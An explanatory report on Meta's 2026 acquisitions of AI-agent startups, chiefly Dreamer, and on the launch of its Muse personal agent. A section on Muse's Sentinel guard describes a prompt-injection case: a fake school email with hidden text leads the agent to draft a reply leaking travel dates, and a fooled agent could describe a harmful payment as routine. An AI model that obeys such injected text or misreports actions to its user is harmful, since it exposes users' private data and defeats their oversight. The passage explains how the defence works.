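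A review would probably not have stopped Meta from buying Dreamer. The startup was tiny, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing for the same customers. The National Association of Attorneys General rightly cautions that a startup's present size can understate its future importance. But Ferguson told MLex that competition among makers of language models was so strong that they were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival. He also told companies using unusual deal structures, "You don't need to do this anymore," and promised them a fair and prompt review.

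The antitrust explanation is therefore weaker for Dreamer than for Groq, where the price was far above the threshold and the buyer dominated its market. Meta may simply have wanted the people and the right to use their code, with no interest in running Dreamer's service. It probably also wanted to move quickly. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the US policy group American Action Forum, lists quick access to talent as one reason for these deals, along with the lack of a reporting requirement. Meta may have had all of these motives, and only its internal documents or the deal's negotiators could show which mattered most.

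### What it means for staff and investors

The buyer can choose how to split its money between the licence fee and the new employees' pay, and the split can matter more to an employee than the total. Suppose a startup has 20 employees, and its investors put in $50 million, which they are entitled to get back first. A buyer wants 12 of the employees and is willing to spend $100 million.

If the buyer spends all of it on the company's shares, the investors take $50 million and the other $50 million goes to the founders and staff as shareholders. An engineer with 2% of their shares gets $1 million, even if the buyer has no job for her. If the buyer instead pays a $60 million fee and offers $40 million in pay to the 12 people it wants, the investors still get their $50 million. Only $10 million is left for everyone else's shares, and the same engineer gets $200,000. (The figures are invented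 and ignore tax. Buyers often set aside money for pay in ordinary acquisitions too, so the real difference may be smaller.)

Employees left behind may also lose their jobs. Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment, according to Warren and colleagues. Windsurf's remaining staff faced a shorter period of uncertainty, because another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business that same month.

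Dreamer avoided the worst of this because its whole staff moved. Anyone who had left earlier but kept their shares would have depended on what the company paid out, with no part of the pay Meta offered. Those who moved gained a large employer but gave up the chance that Dreamer would become worth far more. They may also have less say over what happens to their work. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has warned that companies may hire talented people mainly to keep them from rivals. That does not seem to have happened to Barra, who has since worked on Muse.

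These deals offer early investors a quick return instead of a long, risky wait. The size of that return depends heavily on how much the startup had raised. Microsoft's $650 million fee was half of what Inflection had raised in its last big funding round, so the fee alone could not have repaid those investors, though Inflection may have had cash left. Dreamer had raised $56 million, so a much smaller fee could put its backers in profit, which made it easier to hire away its team without angering them.

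## How does Dreamer compare with the other agent startups Meta took in?

Dreamer's team was the third group of agent builders Meta pursued in 12 weeks. Meta bought Manus, whose agent had millions of users, at the end of December 2025, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in March 2026. It has made several more such deals since. Dreamer was much smaller than Manus and had no known revenue, but it was the only one of these startups whose main purpose was to let people without technical training build their own agents. Meta has since lost Manus because China ordered it to undo the purchase.

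### The deals from December 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Startup and product | Deal and price | Where the team went | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Manus, a general agent for research, coding and other tasks | Purchase, reportedly more than $2 billion | Meta, which kept selling the service | Independent again |
| 10 March 2026 (reported) | Moltbook, a social network for agents | Purchase, price not given | MSL | Unclear |
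| 23 March 2026 | Dreamer, for building personal agents | Hire-and-license deal, price undisclosed | MSL | Barra works on Muse; fate of the service unclear |
| June 2026 (reported) | Virtue AI, security for AI systems | Hiring of founders, terms not given | AI research | Co-founder Dawn Song runs AI research |
| 9 September 2026 (reported) | Stilla, a small Swedish AI startup | Purchase, price not given | Work on Meta Business Agent | Deal not yet closed when reported |
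| 23 October 2026 (reported) | Sundial, AI data analysis | Purchase, price not given | Data analytics unit | Due to stop serving outside customers |
| 4 November 2026 | Conductor, for running several coding agents at once | Purchase, price undisclosed | MSL | Closed to new users |

The table leaves out Assured Robot Intelligence, which Meta bought on 1 May. Its team also joined MSL, but the company develops models for robots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026).

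Stilla and Sundial had narrower uses than Dreamer. Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Meta bought Stilla, which had raised only $5 million, to speed up work on its Business Agent. That agent talks to customers for merchants on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Meta has said that more than a million businesses use it. Sundial's software answers plain-language questions about a company's data. Fischer (2026) reported in *Meta acquires AI data platform Sundial* that one of Sundial's founders, Chandra Narayanan, will lead Meta's work on analytics tools and agents. The other, Julie Zhuo, is returning to Meta, as Barra is, having once been its vice-president of product design.

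Virtue AI differs from the other startups because it protects AI systems and does not sell a personal agent. Song, a computer-security researcher, became Meta's vice-president of AI research. *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) covered her appointment in June. Song described "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier. Her background is useful to a company that wants agents to read people's email, but her job covers much more than agents.

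### How Meta lost Manus

Manus began in 2022 as Butterfly Effect, whose first product was a browser extension that gave access to several AI models. The company launched its agent in March 2025, by invitation only, and videos of it carrying out long tasks on people's computers soon went viral (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). The agent could work through the steps of tasks such as booking a trip or analysing financial data. In mid-2025 the company moved its team to Singapore and closed most of its operations in China. By December its subscriptions were bringing in $100 million a year (China Money Network, 2026, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*).

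Meta then bought Manus. The company did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion. Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service and to add general-purpose agents to its own consumer and business products, including its chatbot, Meta AI.

China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told everyone involved to withdraw. Crellin (2026) quotes the one-line order in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The decision came from an office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and the commission did not name Meta.

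China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus even though the startup had moved to Singapore. The one-line order gave little explanation. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributes it to apparent concerns about the transfer of advanced technology. The Decoder reported that observers also saw it as a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

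By the time China blocked the purchase of Manus, Meta had owned the company for almost four months and had already built its technology into Meta products, which made the order hard to carry out. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase it out, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. The founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Eight days later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion. By July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina (2026), in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*.

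The separation also affected users. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it. It cited regulatory requirements in countries it did not name. Affected users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their files. They then lost access for two days before they could restore them.

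On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. In October it raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report that by June Manus's revenue was running at about $500 million a year, five times the level when Meta bought it. Manus has not said how much Meta got back. Even if Meta recovered its full $2 billion, it missed the increase in value and lost a product that was selling well.

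When Meta hired Singleton's Dreamer team on 23 March, the Chinese review had been under way since January, and the order came five weeks later. Meta therefore had reason to think it might lose Manus and to want other people who knew how to build agents for the public. Dreamer would have been a sensible backup, although nobody at Meta has described it that way. Its founders had shown Zuckerberg the product earlier in the year, so his interest may have had nothing to do with the review.

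### Moltbook and Conductor

Moltbook was a discussion site like Reddit, but built for AI agents to post and reply to each other. It made headlines in late January 2026, and reports that Meta had bought it came out on 10 March. Its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join MSL. Meta told TechCrunch that the hiring "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", according to PYMNTS.

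Agents that belong to different people will sometimes need to deal with each other. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and each has an agent that can read their calendar. The agents need a way to find each other and to identify whom the other represents. Sidekick did not solve this problem, because it mainly passed requests between agents that one user had set up. Moltbook's founders had at least run a place where many people's agents interacted, although chatting in public is much simpler than making plans safely.

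Conductor's app, launched in July 2025, let professional programmers run coding agents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI side by side, each in its own copy of the project. An engineer might have one agent fix a login fault, a second redesign the settings page and a third write tests. Agents editing the same files at once could overwrite each other's work, so the separate copies let the engineer check each result and combine the good ones.

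Dreamer's own engineers worked in a similar way, directing several coding agents at once. But Dreamer hid the coding from its users, while Conductor's users wanted to see and control it.

Meta bought Conductor on 4 November. Conductor's chief executive, Charlie Holtz, said the team would work with Friedman and Wang (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, in August.

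Conductor's users got much clearer notice than Dreamer's. Conductor stopped accepting new users on the day of the announcement and gave dates for winding down its cloud service, which was due to close on 20 November. It offered subscribers refunds and a way to move their work to their own computers. The desktop app is to receive new models and important fixes until early 2027. Ten people signed the farewell message, so its team was probably even smaller than Dreamer's.

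### What Dreamer had that the others lacked

Like Dreamer, Manus was for people who could not program. Someone who asked Manus to plan a weekend would get a plan, whereas someone who asked Dreamer for a weekend planner got an app that could run every Friday without another request and remember that the family had a dog. They could also change the app by asking Sidekick, or share it with a friend who wanted something slightly different.

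The two products have since become more alike. Manus 2.0, released in October, includes Cloud Computer, which can host websites and the code behind AI-generated games, and can continue long jobs while the user's computer is off. Another new feature, Cue, gives agents resources such as an email account and a digital wallet. Manus added these features after leaving Meta, so Meta could not count on getting them. In March, Dreamer already had hosting, databases and a way for agents to share data in one product that ordinary people were using.

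The founders' experience was just as unusual. Manus had built a popular product, but Singleton, Barra and Jitkoff had worked on Android and Chrome OS, operating systems that run other companies' apps. Running such a system involves dull work that users rarely notice, such as reviewing outside developers' apps and keeping old ones working after an update. Meta would have to do the same work if it wanted outside developers to add tools to its agents.

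Singleton and Barra had also worked on watches and virtual-reality headsets. A voice assistant in glasses has little or no screen to show options, so it needs a good deal of information about its user to choose well. Designers who have worked with small or unusual screens have faced versions of this problem.

As a business, however, Dreamer was much smaller than Manus, which had millions of users and $100 million in annual revenue when Meta bought it. Dreamer had thousands of users and an unfinished plan for charging them. Because Dreamer had hardly any business, Meta can only have wanted it for its people, ideas and code.

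### What Meta said it was building

Wang told staff in his post on 23 March that Meta's belief in agents was "stronger than ever". He said the company was building "truly personalized and always-on" agents that could work "across surfaces and wearables". In the tech industry, "surfaces" are the places where people use a product, such as a phone app or a website.

Dreamer fits this description well. Sidekick's memory made agents personal, triggers let them start while their owner was asleep, and their results could appear in other apps. But Wang wrote the post to announce the Dreamer deal, so he likely described Meta's aims to suit it. The description would be better evidence of a long-standing plan if he had written it before Meta chose the company.

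Wang had made a broader version of the argument earlier in 2026, when he said in an interview in India that agents offered some of the best opportunities to give "every single person in the world" a more powerful version of AI. The Dreamer founders had a similar hope, but they wanted billions of people to make their own software, while Wang was talking about giving people agents.

Reports differ on what Zuckerberg told investors about AI agents in January. In Bloomberg's account, carried by the Star, he called improvements to agents "quite profound" and said that Meta's engineers were using them for coding and other tasks. In SiliconANGLE's version, his own team had made the improvements. Bloomberg's more cautious version does not show that Meta had made a breakthrough of its own, since a company can be impressed by agents and use them every day while its own products are behind.

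Meta had the money to pursue the idea. It first announced capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, and Tech Defused reported that a significant part of this was for AI infrastructure and research. By August, Meta was following a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). That averages over $200 billion a year, although the plan and the 2026 figure may not cover the same kinds of spending.

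The $2 billion for Manus would be less than 2% of even the lower figure for Meta's 2026 capital spending, which covers data centres and equipment but not acquisitions. A company with that much to spend can buy several small teams without being sure it needs each one, so the number of deals does not show how carefully Meta chose them.

### A plan or a rush to catch up?

The Hans India's *Meta Taps Former Google Leaders to Accelerate Ambitions in AI Agents* presents Manus, Moltbook and Dreamer as parts of one plan for personal agents that work across devices. The Decoder's headline on the Dreamer deal instead called Meta's agent ambitions "lagging", which would mean Meta was buying what it had not managed to build.

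If Meta was following a plan, it probably knew what it was missing before it started buying, and the teams should do different jobs that contribute to the same product. If it was rushing, it is more likely to have bought soon after its rivals did, collected teams that do much the same thing, and dropped some of the products.

The products fit together reasonably well. Someone could describe an agent to a system like Dreamer's, give the agent long tasks of the kind Manus does, and have it deal with other people's agents through something like Moltbook. Wang had also known Dreamer since 2024, so that deal is hard to see as a panic purchase. But it is easy to find a pattern in a list of purchases afterwards, and Meta has not published a plan listing what it was missing.

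Moltbook is the clearest evidence that Meta wasn't following a detailed plan. It became widely known only in late January, a month after Meta bought Manus, and Meta acquired it about six weeks later. Meta could hardly have been planning in December to buy Moltbook, though it may already have wanted agents to communicate with each other.

In February, between Meta's purchases of Manus and Moltbook, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, to lead its work on personal agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which programmers use to mark projects they like. Reports of the Moltbook purchase came about three weeks after news of the hire, and Meta took on Dreamer's team less than two weeks later.

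OpenAI and Meta wanted similar expertise but had to get it in different ways. OpenAI could hire one person and use OpenClaw's code on the same terms as everybody else, while Meta needed a licence as well as the staff because Dreamer's code was private. OpenClaw had a much larger following among programmers, but its users had to run it on their own computers. Dreamer handled that for its users, which made it a better match for Meta, because most of the billions of people who use Meta's apps will never set up a server.

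The timing is consistent with the idea that Meta was reacting to OpenAI, but does not prove it. Meta took in Manus first, before OpenClaw was well known, so it was already buying into agents. Meta was also not the only company moving at this pace. Dina notes that on the day Meta bought Conductor, OpenAI announced it was buying Pierre Computer Company, whose tools help programmers store and manage their code.

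Meta had started building its own agents before the Manus deal collapsed. Wang was already telling staff in March that Meta was building personal agents, and Dreamer's team arrived before the Chinese order. Deutscher reports that Meta stepped up its in-house work after the collapse, and that this work led to Muse. Losing Manus probably made the work more urgent.

Most likely, Meta had decided by the end of 2025 that it wanted agents for ordinary people and businesses, and then took in good teams as they became available, partly because its rivals were doing the same. Emails or board papers from before December 2025 could show whether it had a more detailed plan.

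Conductor's next product will give further evidence of whether Meta planned the purchase. The team has promised something new for early 2027, when Meta will have had Muse Code for several months. The purchase will seem to have filled a gap if the product gives people a better way to direct Meta's existing agents, but it will be hard to believe that anyone planned it if the product is a second coding agent that competes with Muse Code.

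## What has Meta released since, and is Dreamer's work in it?

On 8 September 2026, 24 weeks after the Dreamer team arrived, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that people message as they would a friend. Barra works on it, but nobody at Meta appears to have said publicly what else the team contributed or whether Muse contains any of Dreamer's code. Muse shares many features with Dreamer, but most are common in other agents too, and it lacks Dreamer's main one, letting people make and share their own apps. Meta has acknowledged that another agent, the open-source OpenClaw, influenced Muse.

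### What Muse does

Meta (2026) introduced Muse as an agent that anyone could use without technical experience. A user can give it a small task, such as sending an email, or a larger goal, such as selling a car for a good price. For a larger goal, Muse works out a plan with the user, then carries it out by opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and gets back to the user when something changes or it needs approval.

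Muse also makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Singleton had also used a recipe and a grocery list as an example, but in Dreamer the job took two agents, with Sidekick passing the request between them.

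At first, only adults in the US could use Muse, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They could use it through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Wheatley's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reported that Meta's employees had already been testing it under the name "Hatch".

Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

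Muse can buy things through Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a card number for a single purchase, so neither the shop nor Muse gets the user's real card details. Singleton used to work at Stripe, but so many companies use its services that Muse's use of Link is little evidence of his influence.

### A separate computer and a guard

Each user's agent runs in its own VM on Meta's servers, out of reach of other people's agents. The VM stores the user's data and passwords and contains a browser, which the user can watch as Muse works. Muse can use a stored password to log in to a website without seeing the password.

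A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse. It checks every action Muse proposes before the action can reach the internet, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. For example, users can allow Muse to read their email but not send any. Axios reports that they can also limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time.

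Suppose an attacker sends a Muse user the same kind of fake school email that could have fooled a Dreamer agent, with hidden text asking for the family's travel dates. The user has let Muse read email but not send it. Sentinel could stop the attack like this:

1. Muse reads the email, falls for the trick and writes the reply.
2. It proposes sending the reply.
3. Sentinel finds no permission to send email, so it blocks the message or asks the user.
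4. If Sentinel asks, the user sees a strange address and refuses.

The protection works even if Muse doesn't detect that anything is wrong, but it depends on how strict the permissions are. If the user had let Muse answer anything that looked like a school message, Sentinel would have had much less reason to intervene.

Muse shows requests for approval on a card outside the chat, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter article. If an attacker has fooled the agent, it might describe a harmful payment as routine in the chat. A separate card gives the user another chance to see what they are approving, as long as the same agent doesn't write the card's text.

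Axios reports that Muse carries on with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised and requires approval only for sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, so that people don't approve requests by reflex.

### Reviews and privacy criticism

The Week's *Muse* (2026), a round-up of reviews, used the phrase "genuinely impressive". In Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, a journalist who had tried Muse for several days called it "OpenClaw for normies" and thought its focus on security would make this kind of product accessible to many more people.

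TechRadar, a technology site, published opposite opinions of Muse. Moore (2026) argued in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* that Muse's designers "don't do real work". Another writer concluded in *I gave Muse access to my personal data* that personal agents would probably change the world.

The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* is by a less satisfied customer. Meta's general safeguard against unwanted spending is that Muse checks with the user before it buys anything. This helps only if the user spots the mistake. Someone who asked for a hotel room may approve the right hotel and price without noticing that the dates are wrong.

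The main criticism has been about privacy. Muse is most useful to people who connect it to their email, calendar, bank and health apps. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) asked whether people would trust Meta with such intimate information, and noted that its press release used the word "secure" 11 times. Sheasha, a vice-president at MSL, has answered such concerns by pointing to the separate VMs and to Sentinel.

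Those measures mainly protect users from outsiders and from a misled agent. To address worries about its own use of data, Meta has promised that Muse will not share conversations, or the data in a user's VM, with Meta's advertising systems. It also shows no adverts in Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, objected that the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Users have to trust Meta to keep the promise as long as it can access their data.

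Meta's answer is Muse Confidential VM, a version that encrypts everything in the VM with a key only the user holds, so Meta cannot read it. In September, Meta said it would release this version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced the release.

Encryption would not hide data that leaves the VM. If Muse orders running shoes, the shop has to know about the order, and many shops send Meta sales data to measure how well their adverts work. Meta's promise covers conversations and data in the VM, so it may not cover a sale that a shop reports to Meta.

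Meta's promise about advertising does not cover training either. By default, the company can use what people ask Muse to improve its models. Users can turn this off, but someone who has heard only that Muse keeps their conversations away from advertisers could easily miss the setting.

Other companies have also objected to agents. Amazon quickly blocked Muse from its site over data security, according to ClawBeat. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Muse therefore can't always do a job, even with the user's permission.

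### New models and other changes

Meta also uses the Muse name for its language models. The agent launched with Muse Spark, whose first version came out in April, about two weeks after the Dreamer deal. Based on Meta's test results, Fortune (2026) judged that version competitive with the leading models but not dominant. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 six days before the agent. Wang said the update's improvements would be useful for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

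On 12 October, Meta released two more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes two new features. Active Memory carries information about the user from one conversation to another and brings it up when relevant. Active Focus is meant to keep a model working on a hard task by having it try other approaches when it gets stuck.

Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark, compared with 8.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the closest rival Meta tested. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 70.5% to 59% on ProgramBench, which requires an agent to rebuild a complete program from scratch. Meta cautioned that it might not have got the best performance out of its competitors' models.

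Dreamer trained no models, so the models Meta has released since are not a continuation of its technology. Zuckerberg said in *Muse Wonder*, a Cheeky Pint interview (2026), that Meta trains its models end to end to be good personal agents. Singleton's team could still have helped Meta decide what its models needed to be good at, because it had watched ordinary people try to get things done with agents.

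Within two weeks of the launch, Meta had released a Mac app and let outside developers build connectors, which link Muse to other services. On 23 September, Zuckerberg presented the Muse Charm, a device for Muse, at the company's Connect event.

He also said there that most use of Muse will be free and that Meta expects to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions" (Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*). A month later, he predicted that Muse would bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

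Reece welcomed a business that does not depend on holding people's attention, but thought it could be dangerous because privacy matters even more for an agent. A fee on transactions would also give Meta a reason to want people to buy more. That could be a problem if the agent makes unprompted suggestions, such as ordering a costume when the user might have been happy to borrow one.

### How many people use it

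More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, six weeks after the launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Dreamer had thousands of users when its team left, so Muse had at least a thousand times as many accounts as Dreamer had users.

Accounts are easy to open, however. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on internal data from some weeks after the launch. More than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way. The others may have been reading suggestions or the results of earlier requests.

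The research firm Sensor Tower estimated Muse's seven-day retention in the US at 30%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). This usually means that 30 of every 100 new users open the app on the seventh day. Dreamer never published its retention, so we can't tell which product people found more useful.

Meta promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. Some of the 10 million people probably tried Muse because they kept seeing adverts for it. Dreamer, a 17-person startup with a waiting list, could not have attracted users this way.

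### Muse and Dreamer, feature by feature

| Feature | Dreamer | Muse | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate VMs | One for each user's agents | One for each user's agent and data | Match |
| Memory | Users could view and delete it | Users can tell Muse to forget things | Match |
| Connected services | Tools, such as the one for Gmail | Connectors for email, calendars and other apps | Match |
| Background work | Events such as an email could start an agent | Muse keeps working after the app closes | Match |
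| Approval of actions | Permissions at installation, then Sidekick's judgement | Sentinel checks online actions and can ask the user | Stricter in Muse |
| Making one's own apps | The main purpose | No app builder announced | Missing |
| Sharing and remixing apps | A gallery and shareable links | Neither announced | Missing |
| Outside toolmakers | A development kit and a promise of pay for use | Connectors that Meta reviews, with no kit or published fees | Partial match |
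| Buying things | Through certain tools, such as Instacart | On many websites, with single-use cards | Broader in Muse |
| Language models | From other companies | Meta's own | New |

A Dreamer user could have 20 small agents, and Sidekick had to decide what information each one should get. A Muse user talks to one agent with access to everything they have connected, so much of Sidekick's hardest work, such as protecting a grocery agent from a recipe agent, is no longer needed. The main danger is what the one agent might send out, which Sentinel checks.

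Muse can still write software. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that he had put cameras in his gym so that Muse could coach him in mixed martial arts. Muse wrote its own code to process the video, and he never sees that code. It picks out still images and gives him advice in the one-minute break between rounds. When it took 30 seconds to reply, he told it to make itself faster.

In Dreamer, the coach would have been an app. Zuckerberg could have edited its prompts and published it in the gallery, where a tennis player could have copied it and asked Sidekick to change the sport. In Muse, the code remains part of the work of Zuckerberg's own agent. He expects everyone to write a lot of code in future, but "they're just not going to know that they're writing code".

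That is close to what the Dreamer team wanted, since Dreamer's users didn't have to read code either. But those users knew they had made something, and they could give it to a friend. Someone who asks Muse for a weekend plan may get an equally good one, perhaps with less effort, but without getting a planner that other people can improve.

### What the Dreamer team may have contributed

Barra's documented work on Muse is the best evidence of a connection between Dreamer and Meta's releases. Bloomberg reported in March that Meta had hired the whole team to work on AI agents. Meta also has a licence to use Dreamer's technology. Singleton and Jitkoff do not appear to have said publicly what they have worked on at Meta, or announced that they have left.

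As far as is known, Meta's leaders have not publicly credited the team. In his first X post about the launch, which Wheatley reproduces, Wang described the product and named nobody. This is weak evidence that the team wasn't involved, because launch posts often leave out the people who did the work.

Meta has been more open about OpenClaw. Soon after the launch, people noticed that Muse's SOUL.md, a file that describes an agent's personality and how it should behave, was nearly identical to OpenClaw's. Friedman confirmed that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse and said his team had found parts of its design "exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder. Friedman had also seen Dreamer's product early in the year. Zuckerberg used OpenClaw for his martial-arts coaching before Muse was working.

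The file is much better evidence of influence than a shared feature such as memory. Any team building a personal agent would want it to remember its user, but few would independently name a file SOUL.md and fill it with nearly the same text.

Nobody seems to have found a similar detail connecting Muse to Dreamer. But Dreamer's code, unlike OpenClaw's, was not public, so outsiders would have had a much harder time spotting anything copied from it.

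The features that Muse and Dreamer do share are common in other AI products. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, the product designer Polat (2026) argues that all of Muse's core components had existed for over a year in products such as Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Reece points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work gives people a cloud server with 8 GB of memory, as Muse does. In *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Schenck (2026) also thought Meta was offering the same sort of thing as the other big AI companies.

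Meta had other people who could have designed these features, including its own staff and, for a time, the Manus team. The founders of Virtue AI joined MSL to improve the security of its agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). They arrived about 11 weeks before the launch, late to design Sentinel from scratch but early enough to test or strengthen it.

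The Dreamer team had almost six months to influence Meta's main agent product, and it would be surprising if 17 people with their experience had made no difference. They may have influenced decisions that outsiders can't see, such as when Muse should interrupt someone or how it should explain a permission. Meta had less obvious use for Dreamer's code. Much of it was for building, storing and connecting many small apps, which Muse doesn't offer, and Meta's own engineers could have built the parts that Muse does need, such as VMs and memory.
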